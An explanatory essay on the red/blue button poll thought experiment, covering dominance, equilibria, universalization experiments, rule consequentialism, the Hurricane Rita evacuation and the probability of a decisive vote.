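# Choices that look safe but can be catastrophic when many people choose alike or cannot undo them

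## The button poll and the ideas needed to discuss it

In the button poll, a thought experiment, everyone in the world privately presses a red or a blue button. If more than half press blue, everyone survives. Otherwise, only those who pressed red survive. Pressing red carries no personal risk, but if most people press red, everyone who pressed blue dies, which could be billions of people.

The button poll is a small, artificial example of an action that protects the person who takes it but does great damage once enough people take it. A bank run is the familiar case. A depositor who withdraws their savings at the first rumour is safer, but a crowd of depositors doing the same can bring down a bank that would otherwise have stayed open. The poll is simple enough to show where decision theory, game theory and ethics differ on such actions.

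### Wording and history

The earliest known version, according to Know Your Meme's *Red Button or Blue Button Question*, dates from 20 April 2023, when a Reddit user posted it to Reddit's polling community and about 4,000 people responded. On 13 August 2023 the Twitter user lisatomic5 posted a version with pills instead of buttons, crediting it to a 12-year-old. It drew 68,774 votes and set off long arguments elsewhere, including one in The Motte forum's thread *Culture War Roundup for the week of August 14, 2023* (2023). On 24 April 2026 Tim Urban, who writes the blog Wait But Why, posted the wording that most people now know, and his post had more than 22 million views within three days. Blue won all three polls. It also led a week later when YouGov put Urban's wording to American adults in *Button-Pushing Hypothetical* (2026).

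Urban didn't specify what happens if exactly 50% press blue. The pill version counts a tie as a loss for blue, and so does *Sawtooth Problems*, a May 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong that treats the poll as one of a family of coordination problems. With 20 voters, each blue press up to the tenth then adds one death, and the eleventh saves everybody. The essay's title comes from the graph of deaths against blue presses, which rises steadily and then drops to zero. The number of blue presses at which the outcome jumps, here 11, is the threshold, and deaths are highest one press below it.

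People also disagree about who is voting, and much of the quarrel depends on this. Urban later clarified that even toddlers vote, each alone in a private room and without help, according to Pirate Wires' *Which Button Would You Press* (2026). In *Sawtooth Problems*, by contrast, children don't vote and every voter is lucid.

### What one voter stands to lose

A payoff table shows what each option leads to in each situation a voter might be in. Commentators usually draw the table for the button poll with two columns, one where blue wins and one where blue loses. The philosopher Nicholas Kreuder does this in *Pressing the Button* (2026), as does the essayist Elias Kunnas in *The Egregore's Button*. But whether blue wins can depend on the voter's own press, and the two columns leave out that case. A commenter on *Sawtooth Problems* avoids this problem by assuming 101 voters and sorting the cases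 by what the other 100 do.

| | 51 or more others press blue | Exactly 50 others press blue | 49 or fewer others press blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Voter presses red** | Voter lives; everyone else lives | Voter lives; 50 blue pressers die | Voter lives; any blue pressers die |
| **Voter presses blue** | Voter lives; everyone else lives | Voter lives; everyone else lives | Voter dies, with any other blue pressers |

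In the middle column the voter's choice is decisive: by itself it moves the total across the threshold.

A voter who presses red survives in all three columns, while one who presses blue survives in only two. For a voter who cares only about their own survival, red is therefore better in one column and equally good in the other two. Game theorists call this weak dominance. Strict dominance would require red to be better in all three columns.

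Many commentaries overstate the advantage of choosing red. Kunnas first says that red strictly dominates blue, but then gives a table that includes a tie and writes "weakly" in the paragraph below it. Pirate Wires says that "you will be better off having chosen red", except in a far-fetched case where the reader's vote decides their mother's fate. That claim is false whenever blue wins, because people who pressed red are then exactly as well off as everyone else.

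The slip matters because a strictly dominant option is the best one for a selfish person whatever they believe about others, whereas red can tie with blue. Let *q* be the probability that blue fails even if the voter presses it. Red gives a survival chance of 1 and blue gives 1 − *q*, so choosing red raises the voter's chance of survival by *q*. If the voter is certain of a blue majority, *q* is zero and the buttons are equally good for a selfish person. Any doubt makes red better, and the advantage is large for a voter who thinks blue might well lose.

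Red no longer even weakly dominates blue once the voter values other people's lives. Kreuder ranks the outcomes as most people surely would: best if everyone survives, worse if the blue pressers die and the voter lives, and worst if the voter dies with them. On that ranking, blue is the better choice in the middle column, so neither button dominates. Kreuder still calls red the optimal strategy because, with more than eight billion voters, a decisive press is close to statistically impossible. That may be right, but the argument relies on probabilities, and dominance was appealing because it didn't require them.

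### Equilibrium

In the table, one voter chooses while everyone else's behaviour is fixed, but in the poll the others are choosing too. Game theorists call a set of choices, one for each person, an equilibrium if no one would do better by changing only their own. This condition is easy to check for 101 voters who care only about their own survival.

Suppose all of them press red. Anyone who switched would be the only blue presser and would die. This makes all-red a strict equilibrium, meaning that anyone who switches alone ends up worse off.

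Suppose 60 people press blue and 41 press red. Everyone lives, and would still live if any one person switched. Nobody can gain by switching, so this too is an equilibrium. The same is true with a bare majority of 51 blue presses. A blue presser who switched would then cause the other 50 to die, but a purely selfish voter would be indifferent because they would survive either way.

Finally, suppose 30 people press blue and 71 press red. The 30 die, and any one of them would have lived by pressing red. A losing blue minority of any size fails the test for the same reason.

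The blue total can take 102 values, from 0 to 101. Of these, 52 are equilibria: 0 and everything from 51 up. These are also the only totals at which nobody dies. Replacing the selfish voters with people who want only to maximize the number of survivors would change which choices dominate others, but the equilibria would stay the same, because a blue voter in a losing minority could still add one survivor by switching to red.

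An equilibrium (in full, a Nash equilibrium, after the mathematician John Nash) is a combination of everybody's choices in which no one would gain by changing only their own. The button poll has many. *Them or us?*, an Open Forum article by the games scholar Steven Conway, describes pressing red as leading to "the Nash equilibrium" and explains this as the best choice for someone pursuing their own interests. A 2023 thread on The Motte came closer. The person who started it named all-red and all-blue as equilibria and added that only all-red was stable. A critic replied that a strategy is not an equilibrium if another player can defeat it by changing theirs. The critic had the definition wrong, because it doesn't matter whether other people could hurt a player by changing their choices.

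The claim about stability still has some merit. A selfish person in a blue majority has no reason to stay in it, because they would also survive by pressing red. Game theorists have a stricter test, trembling-hand perfection, which gives every player a tiny chance of pressing the wrong button by accident and checks which equilibria remain. A blue majority could then fail through a run of slips, so its selfish members have a reason to switch to red, and all-red is the only equilibrium left. This is a real point in red's favour, but when everyone means to press red, anyone who presses blue by accident dies.

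### Why it is not a prisoner's dilemma

People often treat the poll as a prisoner's dilemma, with blue as cooperation and red as betrayal. In the standard story, two prisoners must each decide whether to inform on the other. If both stay silent, each serves one year. If both inform, each serves two. If only one informs, the informer goes free and the other serves three. Informing saves a prisoner a year whatever the other does, so it is strictly dominant. But if both prisoners follow that reasoning, each serves a year more than if both had stayed silent.

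The button poll has no such trap, because everyone lives if they all press the same button, whether red or blue. Kunnas contrasts the poll with a dam that needs half a town's labour. The town drowns if nobody works on the dam, so people gain by working together, whereas nobody dies if nobody presses blue.

The poll is also not quite a stag hunt, the other standard game about trust, in which two hunters can bring down a stag together or each catch a hare alone. Both have two equilibria, but as *The Stag Hunt*, an introduction to the game on LessWrong, explains, the joint catch is worth far more than what a hunter gets by playing safe. In the button poll, the risky option is at best as good as the safe one.

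The structure is easiest to see in the two-person version in *Sawtooth Problems*. Two close friends vote, so blue wins only if both press it. If they press the same colour, both survive. If they press different colours, the one who pressed blue dies, and the chance of this is one half if both choose at random. Neither friend gains anything from the other's death. The essay concludes that the game contains no betrayal, only a failure to coordinate, which seems right for two people who wish each other well.

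Kunnas also concludes from the comparison that pressing red kills no one and that pressing blue can only rescue people who are in danger because they pressed blue. The payoffs show only that the two *unanimous* results are equally good, which is not enough to support this view. If some people will press blue regardless, unanimous red is impossible, and the remaining voters face one result in which those people die and another in which they live. For voters who care about that difference, the poll does offer a joint gain, which makes it look much more like a stag hunt.

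### Two first reactions

Most people have two thoughts within a minute of reading the question. The first is the one a respondent quoted by Know Your Meme gave: "Just press red and go home, everyone lives, the end." This view is not merely selfish, because nobody is in danger before the vote and every voter can guarantee their own survival by pressing red. Someone who presses blue gives up that guarantee and then needs half the world to take the same risk, and it is hard to see why anyone should owe them that.

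The opposing argument is that someone will always press blue. A commenter on *Oooh, a provocative philosophical conundrum* (2026), a blog post about the poll, points out that everyone lives if less than half of voters press red or if all of them do. So a plan for everyone to press red fails if even one person presses blue, while a plan for everyone to press blue still saves everyone if almost half press red. Among eight billion voters, some will misread the question or press at random, and a great many will if toddlers vote.

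Besides confusion, people may press blue to protect someone else who might press it. One participant in the Motte thread was clearly going to press red, then remembered a sister who believes that her husband is colour-blind. She might press blue in case he does so by mistake. The husband knows she believes this, so he might press blue for her sake, and the participant's mother would certainly press it for her daughter. This reasoning led the participant to switch to blue. *Red vs blue*, a parable on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a similar chain in a clan on the eve of a battle. A few hotheads will march whatever anyone tells them, their brothers will march to protect them, and others will march to protect the brothers.

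Kunnas describes this mechanism, in which a small group is committed to pressing blue and others join because they expect more people to do the same, and treats it as a reason to press red. The two sides can therefore agree on how the blue vote forms but disagree about whether the next person owes help to someone who walked into danger for another person's sake. Whatever the answer, how the danger arose doesn't change how many people are in it.

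Neither reaction is a reason to press a particular button. No one dies if everyone presses red, but the same is true of blue, and a single voter controls only one press. The argument for blue also has a gap, which a participant in the Philosophy Forum thread *To blue or not to blue?* showed by writing out the premises: everyone survives only if most press blue or all press red, and at least one person will probably press blue, so one ought to press blue. The conclusion doesn't follow without another premise that connects wanting blue to win with pressing blue oneself. That premise could be that one press has a real chance of tipping the result, or that it tends to match the presses of many similar people. It could also be that a person owes their share of a joint effort whether or not the share makes a difference. A voter could accept one of these claims and reject the others.

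### What the poll leaves out

The poll leaves out a great deal of ordinary life. Nobody can abstain, talk to anyone before voting, or correct the result with a second vote. People caught in a bank run or a panic can usually do at least some of these things. The narrator of *Red vs blue* objects that the effort of rousing half a clan to march could instead go into persuading the hotheads to stay at home. A sensible person would try that, so the parable has to make it too late to do so. The poll also offers nothing to win, since the best outcome is that everyone goes on living as before, whereas most real joint risks offer some possible gain. Real thresholds are also seldom known to everyone in advance.

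Even with all these simplifications, the red button is odd. Pressing it never harms the person who presses it, and anyone can check this in a few seconds without knowing anything about the other voters. Most people would call such an action obviously safe, yet if 51 of 101 voters press red, the other 50 die. It is hard to say when an obviously safe action is not safe, partly because the word "safe" doesn't specify who is safe or how many other people must do the same thing for them to be safe.

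## Safe for me, safe if everyone does it, safe if most do

An option is *safe for the chooser* if the person who takes it avoids the bad outcome whatever other people do. It is *safe if everyone takes it* if no one is harmed when everyone takes it, and *safe if most take it* if no one is harmed when most people take it but some don't. Pressing red is safe for the chooser and safe if everyone does it, but not safe if most people do it. Its defenders tend to move back and forth between the first two claims.

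The table below applies the definitions to five options. The entry for fleeing a storm by car assumes that the roads can't carry most of the region's people in the time available. The shared stock is the fish in an imaginary lake. *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment that used this lake. Twenty people are fishing there on holiday when a more powerful hook comes on sale. The lake's fish can survive one or two people using the hook, but if more than seven do, the fish will be gone by the end of the summer. The last option comes from a variant of the button poll in which nobody is harmed if blue loses.

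| Option | Safe for the chooser? | Safe if everyone takes it? | Safe if most take it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing red | Yes | Yes | No: the blue pressers die |
| Pressing blue | No: the chooser dies if blue loses | Yes | Yes |
| Fleeing a storm by car | No: other people's cars can strand the driver | No: the roads jam | No: the roads jam |
| Taking a little from a shared stock | No: other people can use up the stock | No: the stock collapses | No: the stock collapses |
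| Pressing blue when a failed blue vote harms no one | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Red and blue show that most of the columns are independent. Red is safe for the chooser and safe if everyone presses it, but not if only most people do. Blue is safe if most or all people press it, but not for the chooser. An option can also be safe if most take it and unsafe if everyone does. Most of a ship's crew can sleep through the night as long as someone stays on watch, but if they all sleep, the ship may hit a rock.

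One link between the columns does hold in the poll. If nobody who presses red can die, then nobody dies when everyone presses red. More generally, an option that is safe for each chooser is safe if everyone takes it, provided that only choosers can be harmed. But "safe for me" is a weaker claim than "safe for each chooser", and it doesn't guarantee that the option is safe if everyone takes it. In another version of the lake story, John runs a tour boat and wants to use a new motor oil. The oil raises his profits however many other people use it. If the fishermen all use it too, it kills the fish, and they lose their catch while John loses nothing.

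Fleeing by car and using the new hook are marked "no" in every column, yet both look harmless to the person considering them because they are harmless when few people do them. A driver on an empty road, for example, gets away quickly and delays nobody. Similarly, a bank's decision to spread its risks is harmless when few other banks hold the same assets.

### Everyone and nearly everyone

With 8 billion voters, no one dies if everyone presses red. If 99% press red, 80 million people die, roughly the population of Germany. If 99.99% press red, 800,000 still die.

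Once red has a majority, the toll falls towards zero as more people choose red, but red's defenders can't count on it reaching zero. Suppose each of eight billion voters independently has a one-in-a-billion chance of pressing blue, through confusion or a slip of the finger. The expected number of blue pressers is then eight, and the chance of none is about *e*⁻⁸, or 1 in 3,000. For an even chance of a unanimous red vote, each person's chance of pressing blue would have to be below about 1 in 11 billion.

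Eight deaths would be a very good result by the standards of the poll, and a defender of red could reasonably accept it. But nothing suggests that so few people would press blue, since blue won every poll described so far. Everyone would live if everyone pressed red, but deaths would rise with the number of people who pressed blue, reaching about half the voters if blue narrowly lost.

Blue needs the same care. It is safe if most people press it, but if only 49% do, those 3.92 billion people die. Comparing 99% red with 99% blue makes blue look better than it is, because the second case assumes that most people press blue.

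### The evacuation from Hurricane Rita

Hurricane Katrina made landfall on 29 August 2005 and killed more than 1,800 people. The mayor of New Orleans had put off ordering a mandatory evacuation until the day before landfall. Three weeks later, Hurricane Rita was crossing the Gulf of Mexico. By the afternoon of Wednesday 21 September it had winds of 165 miles an hour, and forecasts since Monday had pointed to the upper Texas coast, according to the storm record of the National Weather Service's Houston office.

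A Houston family had good reasons to leave that day. Officials had asked people to go if they lived anywhere that had flooded before, and they kept mentioning New Orleans. Nobody could yet know that Rita would weaken and come ashore near the Louisiana border. Knabb, Brown and Rhome (2006) found in the National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Cyclone Report* that the official forecasts of 20 and 21 September were late to predict the storm's turn to the northwest. Families who stayed risked their lives, and leaving seemed to require little more than a long drive.

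Estimates of how many people left range from more than 2 million to nearly 3.7 million. Perhaps two-thirds of them didn't need to go, according to a 2008 report for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *Assessment of Emergency Response Planning and Implementation for Large Scale Evacuations*. Many lived inland, out of reach of the storm surge, and left before the mandatory order for the coast took effect at 6 p.m. on Wednesday. Coastal residents who waited for the order found the roads around Houston already full.

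Trips of 12 to 36 hours were common, in temperatures near 100 degrees Fahrenheit, and cars ran out of fuel. The authorities opened inbound lanes to outbound traffic too late to help much. The Christian Science Monitor's *Hurricane lessons* reports that one driver, Hilliard Smith, turned back after six hours on the freeway and drove the 20 miles home in 15 minutes.

Officials and researchers disagree about the number of deaths, but they all attribute far more to the evacuation than to the storm. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's report links at least 106 of about 130 deaths to the evacuation and lists three deaths in Texas as caused directly by the hurricane's wind, water or tornadoes. *Reflection on Lessons Learned* (Baker, 2017) attributes over 100 of at least 119 deaths to the evacuation. Public Health Watch (2026) counts 107 deaths from the evacuation and six Texans killed by the storm.

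The earlier official figures are lower. The Weather Service's Houston office recorded three direct deaths and at least 49 indirect ones, but only in its own part of southeast Texas. Its count excludes the worst accident, a fire near Dallas on a bus carrying nursing-home residents, which killed more than 20 people. Knabb and colleagues reported seven direct deaths across the United States and at least 55 indirect deaths in Texas, six of them from carbon monoxide poisoning rather than the evacuation.

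These numbers don't show that Texans should have stayed home. Although Rita missed Houston and Galveston, some people survived because they had left. Hurricane Audrey killed hundreds of people in 1957, and the National Weather Service's Lake Charles office credits Rita's lower toll to better preparation and response to warnings. Crowding also didn't cause every death on the road, since moving frail people out of nursing homes is dangerous even in light traffic. But many of the others died from heat because the stopped traffic exposed them to it for so long.

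A large evacuation can be safer than this. About 2 million people left Louisiana, Mississippi and Alabama ahead of Katrina, and the commission's report attributes only one death to that evacuation. Local governments had mostly sent people out in stages, and Louisiana and Mississippi opened extra outbound lanes early. The number of people who can leave safely therefore depends on how they leave.

By the commission's figures, roughly one evacuee in 28,000 died because of the Rita evacuation. Each household's risk was small even on the jammed roads, and the delay its car added was smaller still. The evacuation differs from the red button case because the drivers harmed each other and themselves, while pressing red harms only people who chose blue. The best result also required coastal residents to leave while most of Houston stayed, so it would have been wrong to tell everyone to leave or everyone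 to stay.

### "What if everyone did that?"

People often object to a small selfish act by asking what would happen if everyone did it. Philosophers call this universalizing the act. Written out for the man with the new fishing hook, the argument goes like this:

1. If things would go badly if everyone did something, then it is wrong for any one person to do it, unless that person has a special excuse.
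2. Things would go badly if everyone on the lake used the new hook.
3. John has no special excuse.
4. So it is wrong for John to use the hook.

The second premise is a factual claim about fish. Nearly all the controversy is about the first premise, because John's hook does no damage if nobody else uses one. Defenders of the first premise usually appeal to fairness. They argue that John can fish this way without harm only because the others hold back, and that he has no better claim to an exception than they do.

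The best-known similar principle in philosophy is Immanuel Kant's, that people should act only on maxims they could will as universal law. A maxim is the principle behind an act, including its purpose. Followers of Kant often test a maxim by asking whether its purpose would be defeated if everyone adopted it. John's use of the hook fails this version of the test because he wants to catch more fish, and there would be none to catch if everyone used it. John the tour-boat owner passes, since his oil would still make him money after the fish had died.

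Rule consequentialism instead holds that an act is wrong if it breaks a rule whose consequences are good enough to justify it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003) explains. An act consequentialist judges each act by its own results and would let John use the hook if he really is the only one. Both kinds of consequentialist usually want people to follow rules in daily life, because people lack information, make mistakes in their own favour and need to be able to trust each other. They disagree about whether breaking a good rule is wrong on the rare occasion when it does no harm.

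In the button poll, a unanimous vote for either button harms no one, so the second premise is false for both red and blue. Kant's version gives the same result. A person who presses red to be sure of surviving would achieve that aim if everyone pressed red, and a person who presses blue so that everybody survives would achieve theirs if everyone pressed blue. Universalizing therefore rules out neither button, so people need some other reason to choose between them.

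A Kantian might reply that the red presser's real maxim is to protect oneself whatever happens to others, and that nobody could will a world without help for people in danger. This argument may well condemn some red pressers, but not one who sincerely expected everybody to press red. It also relies on a duty to help others, which is what the two sides dispute.

### The fishing experiments

Levine and colleagues suggest that when people ask "what if everyone did that?", they mean "what if everyone *felt free* to do that?" Taken literally, the first question would rule out becoming a dentist, since a society of only dentists would collapse. But most people don't want to be dentists, so letting everyone choose does no harm. The answer to the second question depends on how many people would do something if they thought it permissible.

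They put this in a formula. Let *n* be that number, and let *U*(*n*) be how well things go for the group when *n* people act. The probability that someone judges the act acceptable is then

1 / (1 + *e*^(*τ*(*U*(0) − *U*(*n*)) + *β*))

Here *τ* sets how strongly the difference between the two imagined worlds affects the judgement, and *β* sets how lenient the person is when they do not differ. Approval should fall sharply once *n* passes the point where the fish begin to die.

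To test this, the researchers recruited 1,000 adults through Amazon's online labour market, Mechanical Turk, and told them about the lake. John asks the other 19 holidaymakers about the hook and learns that none will use it. In one version, they have no interest because they already have enough fish. In the other, they would all like to use it but have decided against it to protect the fish stock. John's hook does no harm in either case. Yet 76% of participants found it acceptable for him to use it when nobody else was interested, and only 44% did when everyone else was interested. Versions about mushrooms, birds, rabbits and clams gave similar results.

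A person who cared only about the actual outcome would have answered both versions alike. So would someone who suspected that the interested holidaymakers would give in and use the hook, because with 19 hooks in the water the fish are doomed and a twentieth makes no difference. Such a person would object to John's hook mainly when the total was close to the threshold, but the participants objected even when it was far above that.

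Participants may have taken the others' restraint as a sign that the community disapproved of the hook. A second experiment, with 250 participants after exclusions, tested this by varying whether the hook could do damage. In both versions, all the other holidaymakers would have liked to use the hook but had a personal commitment to traditional fishing. John's using a hook was acceptable to 51% of participants when more than five hooks would wipe out the fish, and to 93% when no number of hooks would do any damage.

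The tour boat case came from a third experiment, in which approval fell from 71% to about 42% when the fishermen also wanted the oil, even though John had nothing to lose. This counts against the idea that ordinary people, like some Kantians, look for self-defeating purposes. They seem to care about how everyone on the lake would fare.

In a fourth experiment, the researchers varied both the threshold and the number of interested people, and approval fell fastest where the number of interested people crossed the threshold. This pattern came from the 27% of participants whose answers changed with the numbers. About 55% always accepted John's act, and 18% always rejected it. The first two experiments likewise suggest that about a third of participants were universalizing. The team also recruited children aged 4 to 11 on Boston Common and told them about a boy who wants to take a stone from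 a path for his collection. The children were more likely to object if all the other children wanted stones too, but about four-fifths of those who heard both versions gave the same answer to each.

The researchers excluded 394 of the 1,000 people in the first hook experiment and half of the 700 in the fourth for failing control questions. They had good reason to be strict, since a participant who doubted that the others would hold back might have been worried about the fish rather than universalizing. But the percentages describe only people who accepted that the others would hold back, and hardly anyone is that certain about a real lake. The study is good evidence that some people universalize even when they know that nobody will follow their example, though it doesn't establish whether they are right to do so.

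More recent work has mostly extended the idea. The 2025 review *Contractualist Moral Cognition* groups universalization with other ways of working out what everyone could agree to. *Social preferences or moral concerns* (2025) adds universalization to a model of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. *Universalization and the Origins of Fiscal Capacity* (2025) uses it to explain why a ruling elite might pay for public goods it wouldn't otherwise provide.

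Economists often give universalization a weight, *κ*, between 0 and 1. In the simplest models, a person gives weight *κ* to how they would fare if everyone acted as they do, and 1 − *κ* to how they expect to fare given what others will actually do. For a selfish voter in the button poll, red's advantage was *q*, the probability that blue fails even if they press it. The voter would survive if everyone pressed red or if everyone pressed blue, so the part with weight *κ* is the same for both buttons. Red's advantage therefore shrinks to (1 − *κ*)*q*, but blue never becomes the better choice.

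Asking what would happen if everyone felt free to press red doesn't settle the matter either. Suppose 60% of voters want to press red and 40% want to press blue. If everyone presses the button they want, 40% of voters die. Everyone would live if nobody pressed red, so red looks wrong. But everyone would also live if nobody pressed blue, so blue looks wrong too. If 60% want blue instead, nobody dies and both buttons look fine. The two buttons always get the same verdict because each is judged by comparing the same mixed vote with a unanimous one, in which everyone lives.

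### Rules that some people won't follow

The difficulty comes from unanimous votes, so an obvious fix is to ask what would happen if most people followed a rule and some didn't. Philosophers call this partial compliance, and rule consequentialists need an account of it anyway. Kevin Tobia points out in *Rule-Consequentialism’s Assumptions* that it would be hard to call a moral code ideal if nobody would ever accept it.

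*Measuring the Consequences of Rules* (Smith 2010) compares two well-known proposals. Brad Hooker judges a rule by its expected results when 90% of people accept it. Michael Ridge averages the expected results over every level of acceptance, from nobody to everybody.

Pressing blue is the better rule under Hooker's proposal. If 90% accept a rule to press blue, blue wins and nobody dies, whatever the other 10% do. If 90% accept a rule to press red, blue loses and anyone in the other 10% who presses blue dies. If half of that 10% press blue, 400 million people die.

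Ridge objects that 90% is arbitrary. It is utopian to assume that everyone will accept a rule, but a rule consequentialist who assumes less has to pick a number, and it's hard to see why morality should depend on 90% rather than 85%. Hooker argues that the rate should be high, because moral rules are meant for the whole of society, but low enough that the rules have to deal with people who ignore them. He thinks the choice of an exact figure does little harm if the resulting rules are plausible.

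In the poll, any acceptance rate above half and below 100% favours blue, provided at least some of the remaining people press blue. The exact rate therefore matters much less than whether low rates are considered at all. If everyone who accepts a rule follows it, and a fixed share of the others press blue whichever rule is being considered, the expected deaths among 8 billion voters are roughly as follows.

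| Share of the others who press blue | Red rule at 90% acceptance | Blue rule at 90% acceptance | Red rule, average over all rates | Blue rule, average over all rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 million | 0 | 400 million | 1.07 billion |
| 25% | 200 million | 0 | 1 billion | 1 billion |
| 50% | 400 million | 0 | 2 billion | 0 |

In the top row, blue loses unless at least 44% of people accept the blue rule. Just below that level, almost 4 billion people die, most of them because they followed the rule. Hooker's method leaves these cases out, but Ridge's includes them and so favours red here. Under Ridge's method, the two rules tie when a quarter of the others press blue. When more than a quarter do, Ridge's method favours blue, as Hooker's does.

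The charge of arbitrariness therefore has some force in the poll, because Hooker's reply works when a rule that does well at 90% acceptance also does tolerably at 40%, and the blue rule may not. Ridge's average also has a weakness, because it gives levels of acceptance that nobody expects as much weight as likely ones, even though the vote will happen only once, at one level.

A better rule might be to press blue if enough other people are likely to, and red otherwise. If its followers guess correctly, no more people die than under the better of the two simple rules, at any level of acceptance. But voters who follow it can no longer appeal to what everyone should do. They have to estimate how many other people will press blue and how likely one more press is to change the result.

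## How much one choice can matter when harm has a threshold

A blue press does good only if it tips the vote, and it does harm only if blue loses anyway. With 101 voters, it is easy to count how often each happens, because the number of blue presses among the other 100 can take only 101 values.

A voter who presses blue dies and saves nobody in the 50 cases where blue falls short anyway. Their vote saves 50 other people in the one case where it is decisive, and it changes nothing in the remaining 50.

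Suppose the voter thinks all 101 cases are equally likely. Pressing blue adds one death with probability 50/101 and prevents 50 deaths with probability 1/101. The expected loss and the expected gain are both 50/101 of a life, so a voter who counts every life equally has no reason to prefer either button.

The sawtooth graph of deaths starts and ends at zero, so its 50 rises of one death and its single drop of 50 must cancel. The same is true for any other threshold. If blue needed 80 presses, there would be 79 rises of one death and then a drop of 79. With a higher threshold, a near miss kills more people and the press that prevents it saves more.

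Hardly anyone would think all 101 cases equally likely. A participant in *To blue or not to blue?* wrote a short program that makes the same comparison for voters who each press blue with some fixed probability. If the other 100 toss fair coins, exactly 50 of them press blue about 8% of the time. Pressing blue then saves 4 lives on average, against a 46% risk of dying. If each has a 40% chance of pressing blue, an even split happens only 1% of the time, and pressing blue saves about half a life on average, against a 97% risk of dying. TheNumbers also depend on group size. With the same 40% chance but only 20 other voters, pressing blue saves 1.2 lives on average against a 76% risk of dying, so the expected number of lives saved again exceeds the expected loss of the voter's own life.

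### From 101 voters to eight billion

With billions of voters, shares are easier to work with than counts. Let *n* be the number of other voters. A curve over the share of those others who press blue, from 0 to 1, represents the voter's beliefs, and the total area under it is 1. The height of the curve at a share *x* is the probability density, *f*(*x*). The area to the left of *x*, *F*(*x*), is the probability that the share falls below *x*. The calculation assumes that voters learn nothing about anyone else's press from their own, which leaves aside blocs of people who vote alike. It has four steps.

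1. Each possible number of blue presses takes up a strip of width 1/*n*. The probability that the others split evenly, which would make the voter's press decisive, is therefore about *f*(1/2)/*n*.
2. If they do split evenly, about *n*/2 people have pressed blue and will die unless the voter joins them.
3. Multiplying these gives the expected number of other people saved by pressing blue. The *n* cancels, leaving *f*(1/2)/2.
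4. Pressing blue costs the voter's own life if fewer than half of the others press it, which has probability *F*(1/2).

A voter who counts all lives equally should press blue if *f*(1/2)/2 is greater than *F*(1/2). This condition does not depend on the number of voters, *n*, because a larger electorate makes a decisive press less likely but puts proportionally more lives at stake. The philosopher Toby Ord makes the same point about ordinary elections in *A new argument for estimating the probability* (2024), where the total benefit of a good result grows with *n* and the chance that one vote decides it shrinks as 1/*n*.

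For a general threshold *t*, about *tn* lives are at stake, so the comparison is between *t* × *f*(*t*) and *F*(*t*). Dividing both by *t* gives *f*(*t*), the height of the curve at the threshold, and *F*(*t*)/*t*, its average height below the threshold. Pressing blue therefore saves more lives than it loses exactly when a result right at the threshold is more likely than a typical result below it.

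### Three beliefs about the other voters

Suppose a voter thinks the blue share could be anywhere from 25% to 75%, with every value equally likely. That range covers half of all possible shares, so the probability density within it is 2. With 8 billion other voters, the chance that one press decides the outcome is 2 in 8 billion, or 1 in 4 billion, and 4 billion lives depend on that outcome. Pressing blue therefore saves one other life in expectation. A voter who presses blue dies if the share is below half, which has probability 0.5.

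A second voter is more hopeful about blue and puts the range at 33% to 83%. The curve has the same height, so the gain is still one life. But only 17 of the range's 50 percentage points lie below half, so the risk falls to 0.34.

A third voter thinks blue will get between 10% and 40%. This range is narrower and its curve is higher, but none of it reaches 50%. The voter has no chance of being decisive and is certain to die if they press blue, so the comparison is 0 against 1.

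The table adds two beliefs. Its last column shows the weight a voter must put on their own life, relative to a stranger's, for the buttons to be equally good. At any higher weight, red is better.

| Blue share among the others (all values in the range equally likely) | Other lives saved by pressing blue, on average | Chance of dying by pressing blue | Weight on own life at which the buttons tie |
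|---|---|---|---|
| 0–100% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 17–67% | 1 | 0.66 | 1.5 |
| 25–75% | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 33–83% | 1 | 0.34 | 2.9 |
| 10–40% | 0 | 1 | None: red is better at any weight |

The second row is surprising because pressing blue prevents more deaths on average than it causes, even though this voter thinks blue will probably lose. A little doubt is unlikely to reverse the result in the last row. If the third voter allowed a 5% chance that the first voter was right, pressing blue would prevent 0.05 deaths on average and cause 0.975.

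### A known lean and an uncertain one

Estimates of the chance of casting a decisive vote in a large election vary enormously with the assumed probability that each voter will choose a given candidate, and the same problem affects the button poll. *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome* (Barnett 2020) discusses an example by the philosopher Jason Brennan with 122,293,322 voters, as in the American presidential election of 2004, each of whom has a 50.5% chance of voting for the better candidate. The probability that one vote decides the result is then less than 1 in 10^2,659. Even if that candidate's victory is worth $33 billion to the public, the expected value of voting is practically zero. If each voter's chance is instead exactly 50%, the expected value of a single vote is more than a million dollars.

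The example treats each voter as an independent toss of a coin whose bias is known. The more tosses, the closer the final share tends to be to that bias. With 8 billion tosses, chance typically moves the share by about 0.0006 of a percentage point. If everyone in the button poll tossed a fair coin, one press would decide the outcome about 1 time in 112,000, and pressing blue would save about 36,000 lives on average. If each voter had a 49.5% chance of pressing blue, chance would have to move the result by half a percentage point to produce an even split, nearly 900 times its typical effect. The probability of that is about 1 in 10^174,000.

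Nobody knows to within a thousandth of a percentage point how eight billion people lean. A voter who is unsure about the lean has to average over many of these narrow peaks, which gives a broad, low curve. Suppose the lean is equally likely to be anywhere from 40% to 60%. The curve's height is then 5, and the chance of a decisive press is 5/*n*, which is no longer astronomically small. A decisive press is so unlikely in Brennan's example because the example treats the lean as known exactly and sets it away from one half.

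Real elections fit the broad curve much better. *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?* (Gelman, Silver and Edlin, 2009) estimates from state polls taken shortly before the 2008 presidential election that the average American voter had a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding it. The chance was about 1 in 10 million in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado. Ord's essay *Casting the decisive vote* describes the 1985 election in the Australian state of Victoria, where 2,461,708 people voted and one more vote in a single district would have settled control of the upper house.

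Ord also proves a lower limit on the chance of a decisive vote, assuming only that the voter's curve has a single peak. The peak can't be on both sides of 50%, so on at least one side the curve rises or stays level all the way to the middle. Its height in the middle is then at least its average height on that side. If the underdog's chance of winning is *p*, each side contains at least probability *p*, spread over *n*/2 possible results, so the chance of a decisive vote is at least 2*p*/*n*. If the underdog has a 10% chance, that is at least 1 in 5*n*.

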